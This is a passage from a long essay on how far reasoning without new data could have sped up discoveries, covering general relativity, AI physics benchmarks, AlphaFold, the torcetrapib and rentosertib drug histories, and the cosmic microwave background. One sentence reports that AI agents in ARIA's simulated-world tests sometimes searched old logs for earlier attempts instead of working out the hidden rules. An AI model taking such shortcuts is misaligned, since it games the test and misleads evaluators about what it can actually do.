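each time round, where a is half the orbit's length and e measures how stretched it is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury goes round the sun 415 times a century, which makes 43. The formula contains no adjustable constant, so Einstein could not have tuned it to fit.

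Better mathematics alone could have corrected some of Einstein's mistakes. Zahavy traces his wrong turn in 1912 to a false assumption about static gravity, which a more thorough calculation might have exposed two or three years earlier. But Einstein could not have learned by calculation alone that Mercury's true drift was 43 arcseconds rather than 18. That figure came from generations of astronomers who had timed Mercury long before he needed it.

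### A rival that was also consistent

The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity in 1912 and improved it in 1913. It was simpler and more conservative than Einstein's, representing gravity as a single number at each point and leaving the rest of special relativity unchanged. The improved version conserved energy, explained why all bodies fall alike and predicted that clocks run slower near a heavy body. In 1913 Einstein treated it as the serious competitor to his own draft theory.

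Logic gave no reason to reject it. Observation did, as the table shows.

| Theory | Extra drift of Mercury (arcseconds a century) | Bending of starlight at the sun's edge (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | 0 | 0.875, if light falls as matter does |
| Nordström, 1913 | −7 (backwards) | 0 |
| Einstein and Grossmann, 1913 | 18 | 0.875 |
| General relativity, 1915 | 43 | 1.75 |
| Observed | 43 | 1.98 and 1.61 (1919) |

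The last column also shows the limit of what anyone could learn from the thought experiment with the box. All three theories agree with the thought experiment that a ray passing the sun falls towards it, like the ray crossing the box, and this accounts for 0.875 arcseconds of bending. The rest depends on how the sun curves space, which does not show up inside a small box. The curvature of space adds another 0.875 arcseconds in general relativity, adds nothing in the draft theory, and takes 0.875 away in Nordström's, so that the two effects cancel.

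So in 1913 the two best relativistic theories of gravity that anyone had reasoned their way to both gave the wrong answer for Mercury.

### What the 1919 eclipse decided

Stars that appear close to the sun are visible only during a total eclipse. Astronomers photograph them during the eclipse and again months later, when the sun has moved away, and compare their positions. The expected shift, 1.75 arcseconds, is about the width of a small coin seen from three kilometres away.

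A German expedition went to Crimea to try this in August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians interned the astronomers. Einstein was lucky, since he was still predicting half the right value. In May 1919 Arthur Eddington observed an eclipse from the island of Príncipe, off West Africa, and a second British team observed it from Sobral in Brazil. The best telescope at Sobral gave 1.98 arcseconds, give or take 0.12, and Príncipe gave 1.61, give or take 0.30. Another telescope at Sobral gave about 0.93, close to the half value. But its images were blurred, apparently because the sun's heat had changed the focus, and the astronomers gave them little weight.

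The astronomers had to decide which telescope to trust. The philosopher Michael Strevens uses the eclipse in *The Knowledge Machine* to argue that such decisions are educated guesses and make scientific reasoning unavoidably subjective. Yudkowsky goes further, and seems too harsh, when he writes in *Einstein's Speed* (2008) that the measurement later proved too imprecise and had favoured Einstein essentially by luck. When astronomers remeasured the Sobral plates by machine in 1979, the good telescope gave 1.90 arcseconds and the blurred one 1.55, so the two results no longer disagreed.

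The eclipse measurements ruled out Nordström's prediction of zero deflection and counted strongly against the prediction of half of Einstein's value. They could not rule out other theories that predict a value near 1.75 arcseconds, including any that nobody had yet written down.

### Little evidence, or good timing?

A journalist asked Einstein what he would do if Eddington's results went against him. He replied, "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord. The theory is correct." Yudkowsky defends this reply in *Einstein's Arrogance*, arguing that Einstein needed strong evidence just to find the theory. Suppose it took 29.3 bits of evidence to single out the theory. Einstein probably had far more, because it would be a strange coincidence if he had collected 29.5 bits, enough to notice the theory but not enough to be confident in it.

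Very little of that evidence can have come from Mercury. Suppose a new theory could have given any drift between −50 and +50 arcseconds, and Einstein's landed within one arcsecond of the right figure. The chance of that happening by accident is about 2 in 100, so the match is worth between five and six bits. That is enough evidence to pick one theory out of fifty, but not one out of a hundred million.

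*Einstein's Speed* suggests that the rest came from the other laws of physics. Einstein studied them and asked what a law of gravity would look like if it resembled them. Maxwell's equations, for example, describe fields that spread at a finite speed, and Einstein expected the same of gravity. On this reading, he depended on data as much as anyone else, but he used data about electricity and light to learn about gravity.

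This is a good account of why so few facts about gravity were enough. Yudkowsky also claims that Einstein made no mistakes that he would have needed further experimental evidence to correct. That is literally true, since the figures for Mercury were old. But he adds that Einstein used Mercury only to verify his answer at the end. This leaves out a calculation in 1913 that showed Einstein's earlier theory didn't fit Mercury's orbit, and the two years he spent defending that theory anyway.

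Kruel thinks the time was ripe for the theory. Riemann's geometry of curved spaces dated from the 1850s, and others had turned it into a practical calculus by 1900. Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into one geometry in 1908. Hilbert was working on the equations in the same month as Einstein, though this is weaker evidence than it seems, because he had heard Einstein lecture on the theory that summer and started from Einstein's physics. In *Einstein's Superpowers*, Yudkowsky himself writes that he stopped thinking of Einstein as a magical figure after reading a history of the earlier work Einstein knew about.

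The two readings are compatible, and the dates give a rough idea of how much each explains. The last important ingredient was Max von Laue's general description of energy and momentum, from 1911, so a faster thinker starting that year could have saved four years at most. One that started earlier might have invented the geometry and Laue's description itself, but it could not have invented Maxwell's equations, which rest on decades of experiments with magnets and wires and were complete by about 1865. By this estimate, better thinking might have brought general relativity forward by four to fifty years.

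One reader of *Einstein's Speed* asked what percentage of the scientists who worked in Einstein's way had been right. Nobody has counted, but Einstein's later career is discouraging. He spent most of his last thirty years looking for natural mathematical forms that would unite gravity with electromagnetism. None of them worked, and he had no observation like Mercury's orbit to check them against.

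### Theories nobody has thought of

In 1961 Carl Brans and Robert Dicke published a theory of gravity that combines curved spacetime with a field rather like Nordström's. With its one adjustable constant set to 5, the theory predicts that starlight bends by 1.63 arcseconds. That fits the 1919 results about as well as general relativity does, but nobody could have considered the theory in 1919 because nobody had thought of it. This version also predicts 39 of the 43 arcseconds per century of unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, and Dicke thought the sun might be flattened enough to explain the other four. Radio measurements far more precise than any eclipse photograph ruled it out in the 1970s.

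The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls such theories unconceived alternatives. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists often accept a fundamental theory because it beats every rival they can think of. That is a good reason only if the true theory is probably among the ones they have considered. But past scientists repeatedly overlooked theories that fitted their evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted. He concludes that today's scientists are probably overlooking some too.

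One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin's theory of inheritance. Darwin supposed that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and build the same part in the child. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered a simpler possibility, that parent and child resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material, as siblings do.

Bayesian reasoning runs into the same trouble. Suppose physicists have two theories, A and B, and an observation E. To find the probability of A, they also need an entry for "something else", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis, C:

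P(A|E) = P(E|A)P(A) / [P(E|A)P(A) + P(E|B)P(B) + P(E|C)P(C)].

Suppose the observation has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.01 under B, and that A and B start out equally likely. The answer then depends on how likely C is at the start and how probable the observation is under C.

| Starting probability of C | If C gives E a probability of 0.01 | If C gives E a probability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
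| 10% | A ends at 99% | A ends at 81% |
| 50% | A ends at 97% | A ends at 33% |

A ends up ninety times as probable as B in all four cases, so the physicists can compare the theories they have, but they can't say whether A is probably true. They might estimate the starting probability of C from how often leading theories in the field have been overturned. But the probability of the observation under C is an average over the predictions of all the theories inside C, and nobody knows what those theories are. A physicist in 1914 couldn't work out how strongly "some theory we haven't thought of" predicted 43 arcseconds.

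Solomonoff's ideal reasoner needs no catch-all because its list leaves nothing out, but no real reasoner has such a list. When somebody thinks of a new theory, Bayes' rule does not settle how much of C's probability the theory should get. Clark Glymour described a further gap in 1980, and Mercury's orbit is an example of it. The drift was already certain when Einstein explained it, and learning something one already knows cannot change any probability. Yet physicists rightly took the drift as strong support for his theory.

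Some of Stanford's critics reply that science has grown so much that its early failures are a poor guide to today's theories. Ludwig Fahrbach points out that scientists have done most of their work in recent decades and abandoned few of the best-supported theories in that time. Stanford answers that modern science may be worse at finding radical alternatives, since grants and peer review favour safe proposals. Other critics say that new theories keep most of what worked in the old ones. General relativity agrees with Newton's theory wherever gravity is weak and things move slowly, so engineers who had never conceived of it still built sound bridges. This overlap limits the practical damage, but someone in 1850 who wanted to know what gravity is would still have been wrong. A third reply is that scientists don't accept every claim by eliminating its rivals. By 1913, for example, about a dozen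 independent methods had given similar figures for the size of atoms.

Stanford's argument supports both sides of the dispute about AI. If scientists keep missing theories that their own evidence would support, imagination has been a bottleneck, and a better thinker could find some of those theories without new data. But a better thinker would have its own catch-all of theories it had not conceived, and could not tell from the inside how much was in it.

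### Could a language model have done it?

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks current language models could not have invented general relativity. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: induction, which finds a general rule in many examples; deduction, which works out what follows from premises; and abduction, which proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. He grants that a language model could plausibly deduce the theory from Einstein's physical assumptions. He doubts that it could come up with those assumptions, because Einstein reached them by imagining what it feels like to fall, and a model trained on text has no such experience. Prediction errors would not have led a model to them either, since Newton's theory made very few.

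The paper is more convincing about history than about machines. Zahavy allows that an AI might well have noticed the clash between Newton's gravity and the new field theories, which is what started Einstein's work. Einstein found the equivalence principle by imagining a fall, but that does not show that everyone has to find it that way. Nordström's theory also satisfied the principle, so finding it did not lead to a single theory.

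In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a direct test of training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes some early attempts. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and told it about observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed, producing plausible imitations of old physics writing. It failed on gravity even though Hla had supplied the thought experiment with the box, which was most of the jump it needed to make.

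This is weak evidence about language models in general. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested the base version of Hla's model on hard school science questions. It got 23.9% right, while guessing among the four answers would get about 25%. The questions' modern wording may have lowered its score, but a model at that level was unlikely to discover relativity. Luo and colleagues also built a larger model with a cutoff of 1913. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13% of its training text, and all of the text is in English, while much of what Einstein read was in German.

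Keeping later knowledge out is hard too. The model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a stricter version of Hla's model, notes that the standard version's training text includes some material from after 1900. *Introducing talkie* describes a stronger model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931, but Luo and colleagues report that the model can name the US president of 1936. So far no such model is both strong enough and free enough of later knowledge for its success or failure to settle much.

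Modern models have all read about general relativity, so researchers have to test them on something else. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one. In one problem, the solver has to redo a published calculation about five-dimensional black holes in four dimensions. GPT-6 Astra, running as an agent with web access, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of $2.33 each. Without the web it got 46, as did Claude Opus 5.5. Each agent attempted the set once. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

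Other physics tests have had the same problem. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that graders had marked wrong and found only 12 real physics errors by the models, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). Low scores on older tests are therefore poor evidence that AI is bad at physics.

In the problem Astra missed, the solver had to find an equation that would produce a given curve. None of the five agents solved it. It is a single question and depended partly on a play on words, but it resembles inferring a law from data. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues studied that task more directly, using a model trained on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws. Zhang reports that the model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system.

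ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, has built simulated worlds with hidden rules that AI agents must discover by experiment. In early runs, agents that could see old logs sometimes searched them for earlier attempts instead of working out the rules.

Chandra and colleagues write that theoretical physics mainly aims to construct theories of the world, and that concrete calculation comes late in the process. They had not seen autonomous agents make a notable breakthrough in the field. In their experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting, though they admit they can't put a number on this.

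Suppose a physicist in 1913 had asked Astra to calculate the drift of Mercury's orbit in Nordström's theory. The correct answer would be seven arcseconds per century backwards, even though the real orbit drifts forwards. A proof or a second calculation can show that the answer follows from the theory, but only observation can show that the theory is false.

Fast calculation would still have helped a great deal. The same physicist could have had Astra work out the drift for a thousand candidate theories and compared the results with the astronomers' old figure. If one in fifty came within an arcsecond by chance, about twenty wrong theories would have survived, and the physicist would have had to wait for a new measurement, such as one made during an eclipse, to narrow them down further.

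## Protein structures and drug trials: what biology's existing data could and could not supply

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. The order of the amino acids largely determines the shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. Biologists had tried for more than fifty years to calculate the shape from the order. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most proteins about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them.

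In principle this is close to a logical question. Someone with exact laws of chemistry, a full description of the protein's surroundings and unlimited computing power could work out the shape without observing it. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), who built the program, write in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that this approach had been disappointing because simulating the forces between atoms took too much computing for even a moderate-sized protein, and the physical models were also not accurate enough.

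Evolution offered a way around this problem. Suppose two amino acids sit far apart on the chain but touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one of them bulkier, the protein may stop working unless the other gets smaller, so over millions of years the two tend to change together. A biologist can line up thousands of versions of the same protein from different species, look for pairs that vary together, and infer which parts touch. *Starting at Go*, an article about the breakthrough, says researchers had begun using such statistical methods by around 2010.

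AlphaFold 2 starts from the protein's sequence, a set of related sequences, and any similar structures that laboratories have solved. It keeps one table for the related sequences and another for every pair of amino acids, and repeatedly uses each to revise the other. The pair table has to describe a possible shape, so the program revises it by considering amino acids three at a time. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. The program then gives each amino acid a position in space, and feeds the result back through the whole network a few times.

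The program learned to do this from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures that opened in 1971. Its developers then used it to predict structures for about 350,000 protein sequences whose structures nobody had measured. They kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores and trained a new copy on both those and the measured structures, which made the new copy considerably more accurate.

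AlphaFold 2 was tested in CASP14, the 2020 round of a protein structure prediction competition held every two years. The organisers use structures that laboratories have just solved but not yet released, so no entrant can have trained on the answers. AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entry's was 2.8. According to *Improving deep learning protein monomer and complex structure prediction using DeepMSA2*, AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of two thirds of the simpler proteins with atomic-level accuracy.

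DeepMind has since published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. A related program, AlphaProteo, designs new proteins that bind to a chosen target.

AlphaFold is evidence that existing data hold far more than people have drawn from them. It predicted the shapes of millions of proteins using archives that any biologist could download. But laboratories had to fill those archives first. Jumper and colleagues report that the structures of around 100,000 different proteins had been measured, and that each took months or years of work. At six months each, that is 50,000 years of labour. AlphaFold still depends on the archives, and its accuracy on a new protein depends heavily on the quality of the related sequences.

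Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology to follow soon after a mind could predict protein structure by thinking alone. Six years after AlphaFold's success at CASP14, molecular nanotechnology has not arrived. This is not quite a fair test, since AlphaFold is a specialised program and he had a general superintelligence in mind. AlphaFold also did not predict structures by thinking alone, and a protein's shape is a small part of what one needs to know to change a living body safely.

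### A drug that did what its designers wanted

In the early 2000s the drug company Pfizer was developing torcetrapib, a molecule that blocks a protein called CETP. CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL particles, which carry so-called good cholesterol, and into LDL particles, which clog arteries. Blocking it should raise HDL and lower LDL.

The evidence for blocking CETP looked excellent. People with gene variants that weaken CETP tended to have less heart disease, and *Unravelling HDL*, a review of the research, describes unusually long lives among Ashkenazi Jews with two copies of one such variant. Blocking CETP had kept rabbits' arteries clear. In early human studies, torcetrapib raised HDL by 60 to 100%, according to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, another review.

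Pfizer then ran a trial called ILLUMINATE, with 15,067 patients who had heart disease or diabetes. All of them took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and a randomly chosen half also got torcetrapib. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was in which group. The researchers planned to follow the patients for about four and a half years and count coronary deaths, heart attacks, strokes and hospital stays for unstable angina.

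Pfizer stopped its trial of torcetrapib on 2 December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days. The drug had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL by 25%, but 93 of the patients taking it had died, compared with 59 in the control group. *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* (Brody, Sitlani and colleagues, 2025) gives the increase in deaths as 58%, with a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 139%. Heart attacks, strokes and the other events the trial counted rose by 25%.

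Researchers later traced harm to aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Torcetrapib raised patients' aldosterone and sodium, lowered their potassium, and increased their systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) by 5.4 millimetres of mercury. These effects were unrelated to CETP. The drug also raises blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP.

*High-Density Lipoprotein*, the article that reports the result in rats, doubts that the side effect explains the whole failure. It supposes that the fall in LDL should have cut deaths by 25% and the rise in HDL should have cut them by 75%. It adds these reductions when it should multiply the risks that remain after each, and it puts the rise in deaths at 25% when the trial found 58%. Correcting both errors makes the argument stronger. On the article's assumptions, deaths should have fallen to 0.75 × 0.25, or about 19%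 of the usual rate, but they rose to 158%. The side effect would have had to multiply deaths by about eight, and it is hard to believe that a modest rise in blood pressure could do that.

A 75% cut from raising HDL was far too optimistic, so the calculation is mainly evidence against the theory that raising HDL saves lives. Dalcetrapib, a similar drug that raised HDL without affecting blood pressure, didn't reduce cardiovascular deaths either. Pfizer therefore had both a mistaken theory about HDL, which a careful critic could have questioned at the time, and a molecule that disturbed a hormone nobody had considered.

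### Could anyone have known?

More thought about CETP would not have helped anyone predict torcetrapib's harms. A brilliant reasoner with only the genetic evidence would have become more confident in the drug. That evidence showed what happens to people with weak CETP, but torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone was peculiar to that molecule. Brody and colleagues note that genetic studies of CETP alone have not reproduced any of the drug's harms.

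Blood pressure was a better clue. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* reports that in one of two smaller trials that scanned patients' neck arteries, torcetrapib raised systolic pressure by 2.8 millimetres of mercury and did not improve the arteries over two years. Those results came out in 2007, too late to matter. But a sharp observer who noticed a slight rise in the earliest patients could have given the drug to rats, which lack CETP, seen the same rise, and looked for the cause. That would have required an experiment, though one that took only weeks and cost very little.

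In *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*, Williams, Murthy and colleagues (2018) measured 1,129 proteins in frozen blood from 494 of the trial's patients, taken at the start and again after three months. Torcetrapib had changed the levels of about 200 proteins, many of them involved in inflammation and immunity. A risk score based on nine proteins rose by 1.08 percentage points more in patients on torcetrapib than in the others, long before the extra deaths were apparent.

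This result is encouraging, with some reservations. Half the patients in the sample were chosen because they later died or had a heart attack or a similar event, so the figure does not carry over directly to the whole trial. Several of the researchers worked for SomaLogic, which makes the test. The score came from years of following other heart patients and was not published until 2016.

Brody and colleagues used genetics to try to link the 200 proteins to the harm. People inherit gene variants by chance, so comparing those born with a variant that raises a certain protein with those born without it is a little like running a trial of that protein. After excluding proteins that cholesterol affects and those with no usable variants, they checked the remaining 95 against 19 health outcomes. Six seemed to influence blood pressure. For four of the six, the predicted change in blood pressure was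 in the same direction as in the trial, and for the other two it was in the opposite direction. If both directions were equally likely, at least four of six would match by chance about a third of the time.

One of the four is also odd, because the genetic data suggest that having less of a protein called PDE5A raises blood pressure, yet sildenafil (Viagra), which blocks PDE5A, lowers it. Brody and colleagues acknowledge the paradox and say that the effect seems to vary between tissues. They already knew the answer, but someone using the method in 2004 would have had a list of proteins with differing results, including two that wrongly suggested a risk of diabetes, and would have had to guess which to take seriously.

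### A lung drug designed with AI

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Untreated patients typically live two or three years. Insilico Medicine, which developed the drug, used AI to choose the target protein and to design the molecule.

Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) describe the work in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. A program called PandaOmics ranked possible targets using measurements of patients' tissue, maps of which proteins interact, and the text of papers, grant applications and trial records. The researchers had set it to consider only certain enzymes and to favour those that were new to the field and that a small molecule could block. It ranked an enzyme called TNIK first.

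Scientists had already connected TNIK with several processes that drive scarring, but nobody had studied it as a target in this disease. As with the hot-air balloon, though on a smaller scale, the pieces had all been published and nobody had put them together. Ren and colleagues had tested the program by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it named targets that the drug industry took up afterwards. This test measures how well the program predicts which targets will interest drug companies, and many of those targets fail.

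A second program, Chemistry42, could design molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK because crystallographers had already measured the pocket. Chemists made the most promising molecules and tested them. The first ones bound tightly to TNIK, but they barely dissolved and liver extracts broke them down too fast. Further rounds of design and testing produced the final molecule. The company says it took about 18 months to get from choosing TNIK to settling on that molecule. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, a review from October 2026, gives the usual time as three to five years.

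After safety tests on healthy volunteers, the drug went into a Phase 2a trial, an early test in patients. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report on 71 patients in China who took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were about as common in every group, though some patients stopped treatment because of liver trouble or diarrhoea. The trial also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) among the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres (−116.1 to 75.6) among the 17 on placebo.

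*Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, a review from April 2026, calls this a statistically significant improvement over placebo, but the published intervals do not quite support that. The groups differed by about 119 millilitres, and a rough calculation gives an interval of about −10 to 250 millilitres for that difference, so chance could just about explain it. The result was still a good reason to run a bigger trial.

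Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in a Phase 3 trial had received the drug. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. The following timetable combines this information with the dates in Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the molecule | about 18 months |
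| From there to the first tests in people | about 12 months |
| Phase 2a, first patient to last | June 2023 to August 2024 |
| End of Phase 2a to first Phase 3 patient | about 25 months |
| Phase 3 and approval | 3 to 4 years (expected) |

AI saved perhaps two or three years at the start. It did not noticeably shorten anything after that, and the gap between the two trials alone was longer than all of the discovery work. If a future AI did the first 18 months of work in an afternoon, the time from idea to approved drug would fall by about a sixth at most.

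### Fifty years of biology in five

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI will speed up biology far more than that. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a huge number of AI systems each more capable than a Nobel laureate. He predicts it would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

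He gets there by asking how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring pilots. Economists call planes and pilots complements, because more of one is of little use without the other. In biology, four things limit what extra intelligence can achieve. The outside world is slow, since cells take days to grow and animal studies take months. Data are missing or too noisy to isolate the effect researchers care about. Living things are so complicated that it is hard to predict what changing one part will do. People also impose constraints, such as the rules on clinical trials. His argument so far is similar to Kelly's.

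Kelly pictured a mind reading all the existing papers, whereas Amodei describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, has robots or people carry them out, and invents new instruments. Over time it would find ways around the scarce inputs, for example by learning from cells in a dish what now requires a live animal.

Amodei's figure of 50 to 100 years depends on his view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He believes better researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often, and gives four reasons. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. The projects are often small and poorly funded. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so people could pursue them at the same time. Many also came years later than they could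 have. For example, he says people had known of CRISPR, an immune system in bacteria, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used to edit genes.

CRISPR is a weaker example than he suggests. In 1987 Japanese researchers found a strange repeated pattern in the DNA of a gut bacterium, with no hint of what it was for. In 2005 biologists noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, a discovery they could make only because they had sequenced many viruses by then. Experiments in 2007 confirmed that the system gave bacteria immunity, and the editing tool followed in 2012. A better thinker with the data available at the time might have cut several years from those 25, but most of the delay was due to missing facts.

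Repeated discoveries are also weaker evidence of skill than they seem. People who have made one great discovery get more money, better students and better equipment, so they would probably make more discoveries than their rivals even if luck played a large part.

Amodei doesn't expect 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them to learn "things that can't be deduced logically". Some commenters in the LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* thought this far too cautious. One objected that he seems to assume AI will stop at roughly the level of the best humans, when AI systems might become vastly smarter and more numerous. Another doubted that anyone could be sure there was no way round the bottlenecks, given more intellectual work than civilisation has ever put into any subject. A third suggested that nanotechnology, or just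 human-like robots, could make experiments at least ten times faster.

Amodei had partly answered this in a footnote. He expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the effect on science will be smaller than people imagine because the other inputs will still be scarce. The readers are right that he can't prove there is no way around this, but they don't describe one. Robots would speed up experiments by taking over manual work such as pipetting and by running overnight, but they wouldn't shorten the 12 weeks a patient has to take a drug before doctors measure her lung function again.

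### How much shorter could the wait be?

On clinical trials Amodei makes a point that sceptics tend to miss. He thinks much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work, because small benefits are hard to tell from chance. If measurements vary between patients with a standard deviation σ, and the drug shifts the average by δ, a trial needs roughly

n = 16σ²/δ²

patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the shift. Doubling the benefit cuts the number of patients to a quarter. In the rentosertib trial σ was about 180 millilitres, so a true benefit of 119 would need about 37 patients per group, twice as many as the trial had. A benefit half that size would need nearly 150. An AI that designed much better drugs could therefore test whether they work in much smaller trials.

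For a harm such as death, which either happens during the trial or doesn't, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of patients who die. In ILLUMINATE about 1% died, and torcetrapib added a little under half a percentage point. The same formula then gives about 7,800 patients in each group. The trial had about 7,500 in each, barely enough to detect the problem reliably. Making torcetrapib work better on cholesterol would not have changed the number needed.

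Amodei notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months, and thinks two months would have been enough. He infers that testing a very good drug could plausibly take about a year. But the vaccine trials were quick partly because Covid was widespread and made people ill within days. Pfizer's trial had some 44,000 volunteers and needed only 170 cases of Covid, which took less than four months to accumulate. Trials of drugs for heart disease or lung scarring cannot gather results that quickly.

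A larger trial can sometimes replace a longer one. If torcetrapib raised the risk of death by the same amount from the first day, a trial with ten times as many patients as ILLUMINATE would have recorded as many deaths in 55 days as ILLUMINATE did in 550. But it would have needed 150,000 patients, and Pfizer took 16 months to enrol 15,000. Adding patients also fails to shorten a trial when harm takes time to build up. The painkiller rofecoxib looked safe in animals and in short human studies, as *Beyond Body Weight* (2026) recounts, and only long trials showed that it caused heart attacks and strokes.

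Early markers can also save time, because a blood sample that predicts a patient's outcome after three months removes the need to wait years. But HDL was an early marker, and torcetrapib improved it by 72%. If regulators had approved drugs for large effects on a trusted marker, torcetrapib would have been among the first approved. The nine-protein score did better in hindsight, and measuring a thousand proteins at once gives researchers many more chances to detect a side effect. Still, the only way to find out whether a marker can be trusted is to compare it with what eventually happens to patients, preferably with several different drugs, so the first trials to use a new marker have to run as long as the old ones.

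Amodei hopes for models of cells and animals, or even computer simulations, that predict what a drug will do in people. Simulations would be best, but they may need a large archive of measured results. Simulating a single protein from physics was too hard, and AlphaFold succeeded because it could compare its predictions with around 100,000 measured structures. No such archive exists for what molecules do to people over ten years. Drug companies have run many thousands of trials, but each covers only one drug or a few, and most stop after months. An AI might learn a lot from cheaper sources such as cells, animals and medical records. The most promising part of the problem seems to be predicting which of the body's 20,000 or so kinds of protein a new molecule will stick to, since AlphaFold's successors already do some of this. A warning from such a program about torcetrapib would have given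 someone a reason to test the rats.

Ageing is the hardest case for all these methods, which is why Kelly chose it. Amodei thinks people might double the human lifespan within his 5-to-10-year period, but he adds in a footnote that they may not know by then whether they have done it.

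## The cosmic microwave background: predicted on paper, found by accident

Nobody at Pfizer was looking for the hormone problem that torcetrapib caused. Two radio astronomers also found the cosmic microwave background by accident, but physicists had predicted it in print sixteen years earlier. It is a faint glow of microwaves left over from when the whole universe was hot, and it reaches the Earth almost equally from every direction. Its discovery largely ended the argument between the big bang theory and the steady-state theory, in which the universe has always looked much as it does now. The discovery is also a standard example of luck in science, so it is a good test of Kruel's claim that intelligence needs luck just as evolution does.

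### A good prediction from faulty work

In the 1940s the physicist George Gamow thought that the chemical elements had formed very early in the universe's history, as neutrons and protons stuck together and built up heavier nuclei. His student Ralph Alpher worked out the details. In their first version the young universe was cold. Peebles (2013) explains in *Discovery of the Hot Big Bang* that the particles would then have combined so fast that no hydrogen was left, yet hydrogen is the most common element. A figure ten billion times too large hid this problem in the paper Gamow and Alpher published early in 1948.

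Gamow first tried to solve the problem with a rotating universe that had bounced. Later in 1948 he found a better solution, which was to assume that the early universe was hot. Radiation would then have broken up each neutron-proton pair almost as soon as it formed, until the temperature dropped to about a billion degrees. With the right density at that moment, about half the matter would remain hydrogen. He needed no new observation for this, because astronomers already had rough estimates of how much hydrogen there is.

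The radiation would still be here, because it has nowhere else to go. It only cools as space expands. When all distances double, its temperature halves and the density of matter falls to an eighth, so

T_now = T_then × (ρ_now / ρ_then)^(1/3),

where ρ is the density of matter. Alpher and a colleague, Robert Herman, started from a billion degrees. Peebles infers that they used a density of about 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ grams per cubic centimetre for that time and 10⁻³⁰ for today. The formula then gives 5.9 K (degrees above absolute zero), and they published "about 5". The measured value is 2.7.

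Peebles writes that Alpher and Herman's number "is not significant". Nobody at the time knew the universe's present density well. They also assumed that nuclei could keep growing by absorbing neutrons, although no nucleus made of five particles is stable. Enrico Fermi and Anthony Turkevich soon found that almost nothing gets past that gap. The density printed in the 1948 paper would have given 19 K, so Alpher and Herman must have used a different one. By 1951 their estimate had risen to about 28 K. The idea of leftover radiation was sound, but they were lucky to get so close to its temperature.

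### Why nobody looked

Alpher and Herman gave different accounts of whether they had tried to get the radiation detected. The historian Kendrick Oliver's archival study, *The lucky start toward today's cosmology*, found that in 1967 Alpher recalled giving "very little thought to the question of detection". In 1976 the two men told the physicist Steven Weinberg that they had approached at least three institutions in the 1950s and had come away believing that nobody could separate such a weak signal from other noise. Physics Today's *Correcting the history of the CMB idea* repeats the later version. Oliver is wary of it, with good reason, since the earlier recollection is less flattering to them.

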